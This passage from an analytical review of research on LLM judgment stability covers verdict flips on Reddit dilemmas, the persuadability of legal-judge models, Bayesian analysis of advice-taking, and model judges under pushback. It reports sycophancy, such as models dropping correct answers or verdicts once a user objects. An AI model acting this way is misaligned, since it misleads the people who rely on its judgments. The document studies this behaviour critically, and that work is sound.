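van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or there is too little information.

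Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changes of viewpoint removed the forum's language and retold the story in neutral first or third person.
- Six persuasion cues added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

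van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the procedure, which they call the protocol. The default asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system prompt, the separate message in which developers usually put standing instructions. A third gave the model only the post, and a classifier then worked out a verdict from its free-form advice.

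The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed from the default. The first row shows the percentage of posts that received different verdicts across three identical requests.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
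| Change of viewpoint | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| System prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Post only | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise, since it is no larger than the first row. But the first row counts a post if any of three answers differs, whereas the other rows compare one new answer with the usual one. The comparable noise is probably about half as large. This would explain why DeepSeek appears to change more when nothing has changed (13.4%) than after an edit (8.2%). Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect.

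The effect of viewpoint is much larger, but storytelling is only part of the cause, because the retold posts also came with different answer labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of the forum's "You're the Asshole". People can be at fault without being assholes, so some of the changed verdicts may be sensible answers to a slightly different question.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison exaggerates this, because the protocol rows come from a special sample of 1,200 texts, in which they included equal numbers of four verdicts according to GPT-4.1. Verdicts that blame the other party were the most stable, and they made up 55.6% of the verdicts on the original posts but only a quarter of this sample. Even plain repetition would probably cause more flips in such a sample. The last row is doubtful for another reason.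 When two people labelled some of the free-form advice, the classifier matched their choice among the five verdicts only about half the time.

Still, flip rates above 20% are hard to dismiss as noise. They also resemble findings from smaller models. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons when they reframed a scenario within a single school of ethics.

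### A tilt towards exonerating the narrator

Changing the protocol flipped 4,026 verdicts in the special sample. About half of these flips changed whether the narrator was blamed. Of those, 1,715 cleared a narrator blamed under the default protocol and 395 did the reverse, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator in half of the cases, so a surplus of blamed narrators doesn't explain the imbalance.

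The posts without instructions contributed most to the imbalance, with 775 flips in one direction and 100 in the other. Excluding these posts, the ratio is 940 to 295, about 3.2 to 1. Models given only a story often respond with sympathy and practical advice, and the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this a bias towards exoneration. But the direction depends on which protocol they count from. Had they used another protocol as the default, the same disagreements would appear as a tilt towards blame. Their data fit equally well with the claim that asking for an immediate verdict makes models too harsh, and without an answer key nobody can say which protocol is closer to the truth. Nor do models drift towards exoneration whenever something changes. When the researchers rewrote the posts and kept the default protocol, 5,426 flips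 went towards blaming the narrator and 3,283 the other way.

### Whether reasoning steadies the verdict

Reasoning was linked to only slightly more consistent verdicts across different question layouts in the two closest comparisons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the same sample to four reasoning models under the three protocols that had instructions. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three protocols 69.2% of the time with thinking switched on and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3, the ordinary model it was built from. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but these models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

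The researchers then searched the reasoning traces for verification, such as reconsidering a first leaning or making the best case for the other side. A model's verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time on scenarios where its traces showed verification under all three protocols, and 76.2% of the time on scenarios where they showed none.

Hard cases probably cause both the verification and the disagreement, rather than verification unsettling the verdict. Different models also disagreed far more on the scenarios with the most verification (24.6% agreement, against 81.7% on those with the least), as they would if those cases were harder. Claude and DeepSeek provide a better test. If verification itself halved agreement, switching on a model's thinking should have lowered agreement noticeably, but agreement rose slightly. Thinking could have some other benefit that hides the harm from verification,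 but the results can be explained without one.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also believe that difficulty triggers verification, because when one model verified on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time. This evidence is shakier than it looks. They report in one place that 45.8% of all traces contained verification, and in another that 85.6% did. If the lower figure is right, the models were clearly reacting to the same cases. If the higher one is right, 85.2% is just what chance would produce.

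A direct test would have a model judge the same dilemma many times and compare the runs that contain verification with those that don't, as Nyandwi and colleagues did with self-correction in mathematics.

### How much the advocate matters

In court, unlike on the forum, a decision-maker is supposed to respond to how each side presents its case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how strongly models do so in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. They then gave 20 judge set-ups (models at various reasoning settings) the facts and one argument for each side, always written by different advocates.

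Each advocate appeared at random on either side. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. All 20 set-ups scored above 0. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

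In two further tests, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and gave the judge a single argument against the verdict it had reached with no arguments at all. Here are six of the judges:

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins (%) | Verdict changes when order is reversed (%) | Verdict changes after one opposing argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67 | 11 | 7 |
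| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Mistral Small | 72 | 35 | 75 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 |

Each figure in the first column rests on just over 100 trials, so small differences mean little.

GPT-5-nano seems to resist good advocates only because it can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. It looks like the most independent judge in the first column, but it gave way to a single argument 82% of the time, and reversing the order changed its verdict about half the time. Gemini's verdicts were steady in all three tests, which suggests that it judges each case independently.

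Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed 11% to 58% of verdicts. Suttle and Lillis compare this with how often each judge gave its usual verdict when it saw no arguments, and conclude that order had a substantial effect on nearly all of them. This is doubtful for the steadiest judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two identical requests would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, and the 11% of its verdicts that changed are no evidence of an order effect. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two identical requests would disagree at most 6% of the time, and the 18% of its verdicts that changed probably do reflect the order.

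### When a change of verdict is proper

Suttle and Lillis don't say how persuadable a model should be, because a judge should be open to argument without always siding with the better speaker. Whether a change of verdict is justified depends on its cause. A hearing is meant to let arguments change the verdict, for example by pointing out a precedent the judge had missed. The order of the arguments has no bearing on the law, so a change caused by order is always a fault.

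Some of the persuasion cues in the forum study fall between these extremes. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds a fact that could reasonably count against them, while one who says "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds only an opinion. In the dispute about tea, the second statement replaced the narrator's closing question about whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions were the same in both versions, though the models may have treated the statement as a sign of his attitude.

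Suttle and Lillis tested whether their judges were responding to legal content or to style. They had two advocate models argue against copies of themselves and gave only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. Across four judges, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, so content had some effect. But the margins were usually small. The better-informed copy won between 51% and 68% of trials, and only one result was statistically significant on its own.

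Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may be responding to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their choices are a poor standard for assessing the models.

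The clearest case of improper persuasion comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it was given the facts with one opposing argument, it departed from its original verdict 11% of the time. When a user made the same argument in reply to that verdict, with the verdict still in view, it changed its verdict 55% of the time. The argument's legal merit was the same in both cases, so merit can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict slightly less often when it also saw its earlier answer (11%) than when it saw only the argument (17%).

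## Seeing an earlier answer and hearing another's advice

Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily gave up a legal verdict when a user objected, but this result is hard to interpret because two things changed at once. The model could see its earlier verdict, and a user was disagreeing with it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separately varied the advice and the visibility of the earlier answer. They wanted to explain why a language model can stick to its first answer in one conversation and drop it at the first objection in another.

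### The two-turn test

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, which made the questions hard enough that the model got only about three-quarters right.

After the model had chosen, the researchers sent a second message and varied three things:

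- the model's first answer, which was either visible or replaced by "xx"
- the answer of another language model, the adviser, which agreed, disagreed or was itself replaced by "xx"
- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%

The message ended by allowing the model to change its answer. There were 36 conditions in total, and the model was asked every question in each one.

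The researchers invented the adviser and made it agree or disagree with the model regardless of whether the model was right. The experiment therefore shows how far advice shifts the model's answers, which the researchers could compare with how far it should shift them, but it can't show whether advice makes the answers more accurate.

The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the letter of its answer, rescaled to match how often it was right on 40,000 other questions, rather than by asking how confident it was. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.88). Measuring it also adds nothing to the conversation, so the researchers could record the model's confidence in its first answer and then hide that answer completely, which is impossible with people because they remember what they chose.

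### The pull of a visible answer

The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues don't state the figure for when the earlier answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, but it can be calculated from the average.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing advice | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
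| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The row without advice shows the effect of visibility most clearly. When the first answer was hidden, the second message contained nothing relevant to the question, so the 12% of answers that changed are noise from random sampling and the new wording. This noise disappeared when the answer was visible, even though the model had learned nothing new about latitudes.

Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, again without any new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

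### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to change one's mind. If *p* is the initial confidence in an answer and *r* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the new confidence should be

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its first answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that the adviser is right and the model wrong is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Given the disagreement, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. An ideal observer would therefore keep its answer, and would switch only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own initial confidence.

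When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as this rule allows after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large as the rule allows would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

Gemma nearly always followed the more accurate advisers, so Kumaran and colleagues ran 10,000 questions per condition with less accurate ones to find how confident the model had to be to keep its first answer. They found a sharp threshold in initial confidence, below which Gemma almost always changed its answer and above which it mostly kept it.

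| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In effect, Gemma treated an adviser with 70% accuracy as if it were right 96% of the time. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which the prompt described as random chance, was worthless, but Gemma still usually followed it unless its own confidence was above 77%.

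With a real adviser, this could lead to more wrong answers. If a model is 90% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, keeping the first answer would be right in about 79 of 100 such cases and switching in only 21. Gemma would usually switch. The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on every question, but a real one would probably do better on easy questions, where the model is also confident. That might justify some of the switching, but not switching on advice that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

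Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model overweights opposing advice but not agreeing advice. Part of this difference comes from how they measured it. Confidence of 80% can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20. If an adviser with 90% accuracy agrees, Bayes' rule raises confidence to 97%, so even a jump to complete certainty would be only 1.16 times the correct increase. The measured ratio of 1.10 is therefore weak evidence that the model weighs agreement properly.

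Gemma's unearned confidence in an answer it could see also offset its overreaction to criticism. With opposing advice, its final confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when it was visible. The two biases may not offset each other in another model.

### Copying or loyalty

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, without using the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own right answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not blindly copying on this easy task. Copying could still play a part on hard questions, where the model has less basis for rejecting the visible answer.

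In another test, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't need to rely on memory. It still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (17.2% of the time) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

The bias was strong when the prompt labelled the first answer as Gemma's own, but it disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another language model of similar size. In the second case, Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

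Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect in six open models. They placed an answer to an exam question either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. They tested all four options of each question, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having chosen the answer itself.

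Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which improved calibration. But three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. They report no separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and their plots show little separation between the two. Relabelling an answer makes a model less overconfident, but it may not help anyone find the errors.

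### Other models and other tasks

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude test with three more models, with the answer options closer together for the two OpenAI models. The first two columns show how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice. The last two cover cases where the first answer was hidden, and show the change in the model's confidence as a multiple of the change Bayes' rule implies.

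| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Opposing advice | Agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

GPT-4o readily changed its answer after opposing advice, even when it could see its first answer. Without advice, showing it that answer cut its rate of changes from 35.2% to 0.7%. GPT-4o may overreact to criticism less than the table suggests, because its confidence was already 15 points too low after a second message with no advice and its first answer hidden. This was about half the shortfall that followed opposing advice.

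The result for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, suggests that thinking before answering doesn't stop a model from preferring an answer it can see. That test used only 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to measure confidence. A small DeepSeek model failed to use the advice, changing its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%).

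These models are now old, and the main experiment was very different from how people use current ones. Gemma had to answer with a letter, without reasoning, and the adviser gave no argument. The pattern did extend beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer. The statistical model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems.

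### Too much weight on advice, or too little on the first answer

A model can overreact to criticism without overrating the critic, if it gives too little weight to what it already had. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this in more than ten million trials with twelve open models. For a question with two options, their formula amounts to

odds after advice = (odds before)^*w* × strength of the advice

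Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65.

At *w* = 0.4, an initial confidence of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) counts as only 64% (1.74 to 1). An objection from an adviser with 70% accuracy, given exactly its proper strength, then lowers confidence to 43% and changes the answer. The same discount would limit the rise in confidence when the adviser agrees, so it could also explain part of the asymmetry in Gemma 3. This is only a possible explanation, because Kawada and Kellis tested different models from Kumaran and colleagues.

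They also derive how accurate an adviser has to be before it is worth consulting:

break-even accuracy = (*G* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

Here *G* is the model's accuracy alone, *R* its accuracy after right advice and *W* its accuracy after wrong advice. For example, if a model got 80% right alone, 95% after right advice and 30% after wrong advice, advice would improve its accuracy only if the adviser were right more than 77% of the time. For a weaker model with accuracies of 50%, 90% and 20%, the threshold is 43%. An adviser that is right 60% of the time would therefore help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. Kawada and Kellis found the same pattern in their experiments.

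Models sometimes followed wrong advice even when they were able to detect the error. On SAT-type logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Stav and colleagues found that self-critique worked well on such problems, but their prompt explicitly told the model to check each condition. A model may not do this when it simply receives a solution along with the problem.

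How the adviser is described also matters. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was right half the time, so it carried no information. On questions about short passages, models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it supposedly came from experts and 16.0% when it supposedly came from other language models. Without advice, they got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so advice attributed to other language models raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

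That is a much weaker influence than in the latitude test, where advice from one fictitious model usually changed Gemma's answer. The passages contained the information needed to answer, and the models were probably more confident. The prompt also gave no accuracy figure for the advisers.

Models can also respond too little to contrary evidence. *BASIL* (2025), which uses Bayes' rule to separate deference to users from reasonable updating, allows for models updating too little as well as too much. *DERELAB* (2026) tested conclusions that a new fact can overturn, as when we assume that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the new fact weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. Extended thinking reduced this bias in Qwen3-32B. The results may differ from Gemma's because the new fact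 didn't supply a replacement answer, so the model had to work out the consequence.

### What to show a reviewer

Seeing the earlier answer can affect whether a reviewer changes it, so a fair comparison has to keep this condition the same. Suppose a developer tests a critique with the first answer visible, but uses a control in which the model answers afresh. Without any advice, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when it answered afresh and none when it could see its first answer. The mismatched control would therefore make the critique seem to change fewer answers than it does.

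Hiding the first answer, or presenting it as someone else's, to get an independent second opinion may have little benefit in realistic reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a model's reviews of its own work in a fresh session and in the original one, though the experiment was small and some of its records were unverified.

Hiding the first answer also made Gemma more susceptible to bad advice. It would be safer to get the second opinion before the reviewer sees any criticism, and then compare the two answers. If the model's confidence is well calibrated and the adviser's accuracy is known, a program can combine them with Bayes' rule and return the 63% that Gemma would have missed. But developers rarely know an adviser's accuracy that precisely, and a critic usually offers an argument as well as an answer.

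## Challenging a model judge's verdict

The simplest challenge questions an answer without offering another answer or an argument. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects accuracy. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, performed up to seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether an argument is valid or a summary is accurate. A simulated user then questioned each answer in one of five ways, and the model could confirm or change it.

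In 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average when challenged, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The challenge "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57% and lowered it by 23. Every model lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3. The experiment had no control that repeated the question without expressing doubt, so the effect of doubt can't be separated from the effect of asking again.

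Laban and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and artificial conversations in which the model changed its answer only when it was wrong. Its average loss of accuracy after a challenge fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. But they point out that a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy, so a small loss doesn't prove good judgement.

### Nine judges under increasing pressure

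Someone might object to a model judge's verdict, for example by appealing against a decision to remove a post. *Jagged Judges*, the Meta study from August 2026, covers nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They decided whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether AI had written it, and whether a reply to a political question hedged or refused. These questions, with different datasets and two answer scales (two options or five points), made up 14 judging tasks. On the five-point scale, a verdict counts as changed if it moves at least two places.

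The researchers first tried trivial perturbations such as plain repetition, then four scripted challenges: mild doubt, a counterargument, claimed authority and claimed consensus. Other models wrote the arguments for the last three in advance. The claimed authority challenge attributes its argument to an expert with 15 years of experience, and the claimed consensus challenge presents one argument from each of three invented reviewers.

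They repeated each of the four challenges for ten turns, and also ran a version that rotated through them. In the final test, a separate persuader model read the conversation and wrote a new reply each turn, for up to ten turns. Every challenge was an argument against the judge's first verdict, whether or not that verdict was right, except for mild doubt on the two-option scale, which was only a request for a second look.

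The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the first one.

| Challenge | Two options, 1 turn | Two options, 10 turns | Five points, 1 turn | Five points, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| All four in rotation | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
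| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

In the paper's headline figures, verdicts changed 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% under adaptive persuasion, compared with 2% to 9% under trivial perturbation. These ranges are hard to compare. The 2% to 9% range is across judges, while the other two are across tasks. The 25% to 71% range matches only the results for claimed consensus on the two-option scale; on one five-point task, a counterargument changed just 2.2% of verdicts. The 62% to 91% range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. A single persuader changed about half of verdicts, as the table shows.

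Attributing an argument to an expert added only about two points to its effect on two-option verdicts. Claiming that several reviewers agreed had a much larger effect, but that challenge also included three arguments instead of one, so the claimed agreement may not explain all of the increase. Repeating a milder challenge had almost no effect after the second turn, whereas the adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts throughout.

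A judge that gives stable verdicts under repetition may still change them when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine models under trivial perturbation, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. *Who Flips?*, a 2026 study of seven leading models, found that models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how often they gave up right answers, and that this depended more on which model was challenged than on which model argued against it.

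Reasoning may explain some of these differences. The three judges that reasoned before answering (Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) held their verdicts most often, keeping 79% to 81% averaged over all the challenges. The Claude models kept 51% and GPT-5 kept 42%, all with reasoning switched off. Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so comparing Grok-4.1 with and without reasoning gives better evidence that reasoning helps a judge resist. Without reasoning, it kept only 65%. This doesn't establish that the judge was right to resist, and the three reasoning judges also changed their verdicts most often under trivial perturbation.

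The choice of items also raised the rates. The researchers picked borderline cases for most of the datasets because verdicts on easy ones would rarely change. When they took a random sample from one safety dataset, claimed consensus changed 16.3% of two-option verdicts, down from 29.0%, and mild doubt changed 19.6%, down from 28.0%. The share changed by at least one persuader stayed at about 70%. A scripted objection is therefore less effective on ordinary items than the main results suggest, but a persistent opponent may be just as effective. This comparison covers only one dataset and one scale.

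### Two options or five points

Judges changed 14.0% of their two-option verdicts and 0.5% of their five-point scores after one expression of mild doubt. After ten turns of claimed consensus, the two rates were nearly equal. Two-option verdicts usually changed immediately or not at all, while five-point scores changed gradually over several turns.

The scoring rule accounts for part of the early gap. A judge that narrowly rates a reply safe can switch to "unsafe" after a slight change in its assessment. The same change might move a five-point score from 2 to 3, which the rule doesn't count.

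Two-option verdicts also tended to move towards the restrictive label, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while five-point scores tended to move towards the permissive end. On the hedging task, 87.5% of two-option changes went towards "hedged", compared with 27.8% of five-point changes. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a five-point score can move towards a permissive rating in small steps, while a two-option verdict needs a full reversal. This could explain why five-point scores move gradually, but not why they move towards the permissive end.

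The mix of initial verdicts could also explain the direction of the changes. If a judge first labels 80 of 100 replies "not hedged", and every verdict is equally likely to change, about 80% of the changes will be to "hedged". A different mix of initial verdicts on the five-point scale could send most changes the other way, even if the judge favoured neither side.

### Whether pressure corrupts

Five of the six datasets have labels that can serve as ground truth. On these, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under the scripted challenges moved away from the label, as did 70% under adaptive persuasion. *Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure makes verdicts worse, and that sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment.

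The figures support the claim about accuracy, because the judges lost more right verdicts than they gained. But the claim about sycophancy needs another comparison. With *a*, *b* and *f* again standing for starting accuracy, corruption rate and correction rate, on a two-option task

share of changes that corrupt = *ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

If right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to change, *b* and *f* are equal and the share is *a*. For a judge that starts at 80% accuracy and changes verdicts at random, 80% of the changes will be for the worse. If the share is below 80%, wrong verdicts were more likely to change than right ones.

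*Jagged Judges* doesn't report the judges' starting accuracy. The only figure it gives, 60%, comes from an invented five-item example. The table therefore uses the paper's results to show how many times as likely a wrong verdict would be to change as a right one at different starting accuracies.

| Starting accuracy | If 60% of changes corrupt | If 70% of changes corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
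| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 3.9 |

If the judges started at 60% accuracy, the scripted challenges would have changed right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate. At 80%, the challenges would have changed wrong verdicts noticeably more often than right ones but still lowered accuracy. The judges probably started below their usual accuracy because the items were borderline, but how far below is unknown. The reported shares also combine the two scales, and the formula applies strictly only to two-option verdicts.

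The rise to 70% under adaptive persuasion could come from persuaders changing more verdicts, rather than from any special skill at defending falsehoods. Suppose a judge has 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones. A scripted challenge changes 15 of the right verdicts and 10 of the wrong ones, so 60% of the changes turn a right verdict into a wrong one. A persistent persuader changes 42 of the right verdicts and 18 of the wrong ones, which raises that share to 70%. Because only 20 verdicts were wrong to begin with, at least 40 of the persuader's 60 changes had to be to right ones.

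Only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge produced significantly more corrections than corruptions, all on the five-point scale. On WildGuard, a safety dataset, 61.2% of changes after a counterargument and 57.1% after claimed authority were corrections. On ToxiGen, a toxicity dataset, 58.0% of changes after claimed consensus were corrections. The WildGuard results look fragile because judges changed only 3.4% and 3.9% of those verdicts, respectively, or about 31 and 35 changes if each of nine judges rated 100 items once. Splits of 61% and 57% could easily be chance in samples that small, so the significance tests must have used a larger count, perhaps with several changes per item. The other 57 results need not all show harm, since a result can fall short of a significant improvement without being a decline.

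FlipFlop provides the starting accuracies that the Meta study lacks. GPT-4 began with 88.4% of answers right, then changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. That makes about 9.2 changes from right answers and 3.5 from wrong ones per 100 questions, so 72% of its changes abandoned a right answer, compared with 88% if they had been random. GPT-4's changes were selective, but not selective enough to avoid a loss. Claude 1.3 started at about 77% on the tasks it took part in. Some 74% of its changes abandoned a right answer, which is close to random. (A few of the tasks had four options, so a model could also swap one wrong answer for another.)

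Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also lost accuracy after pushback. They initially got 79% to 85% of answers right, so to break even, a challenge had to be four to six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one, which few challenges could achieve. The Qwen model changed more answers after "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal, while the reverse was true of the Llama model.

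### When half of the first answers are wrong

A challenge can improve accuracy if the first answers are poor enough. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) chose multiple-choice questions so that each of eight models initially answered about half correctly. They then showed each model the reasoning of another model that disagreed with it. When the first answer was wrong, they always used a challenger that had answered correctly.

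The models switched to the challenger's answer in 66.4% of cases where their own was wrong and 45.2% of cases where it was right. At those rates, accuracy would rise from 50% to about 61%, but fall from 80% to about 57%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of just under 60%. A study can therefore find that pushback helps or harms largely because of the questions it uses, even if the models respond in the same way.

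*Jagged Judges* challenged every verdict. In practice, people presumably appeal more often when a verdict is wrong, so appealed verdicts would be less accurate than the rest, and a judge that reconsiders only those could improve overall.

Kim and Khashabi also compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement. A model either received the other argument as a user's reply to its answer, or saw both answers side by side and chose between them. The average switching rate was 56.1% with the user's reply and 43.6% side by side, mostly because models kept more of their right answers. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers when a user disagreed and 43.4% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini, however, switched more often side by side. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and asking the model to compare the disputed answer with the alternative. Even then, a model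 with 80% starting accuracy would drop to about 66% at the side-by-side switching rates.

When the user just wrote that the answer should be a particular letter, the models gave up 75.7% of their right answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones. A full argument changed fewer of both. The bare assertion gave the models no reasons to change their answers, so in many cases they must have been responding to the user's insistence.

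### Correction and capitulation

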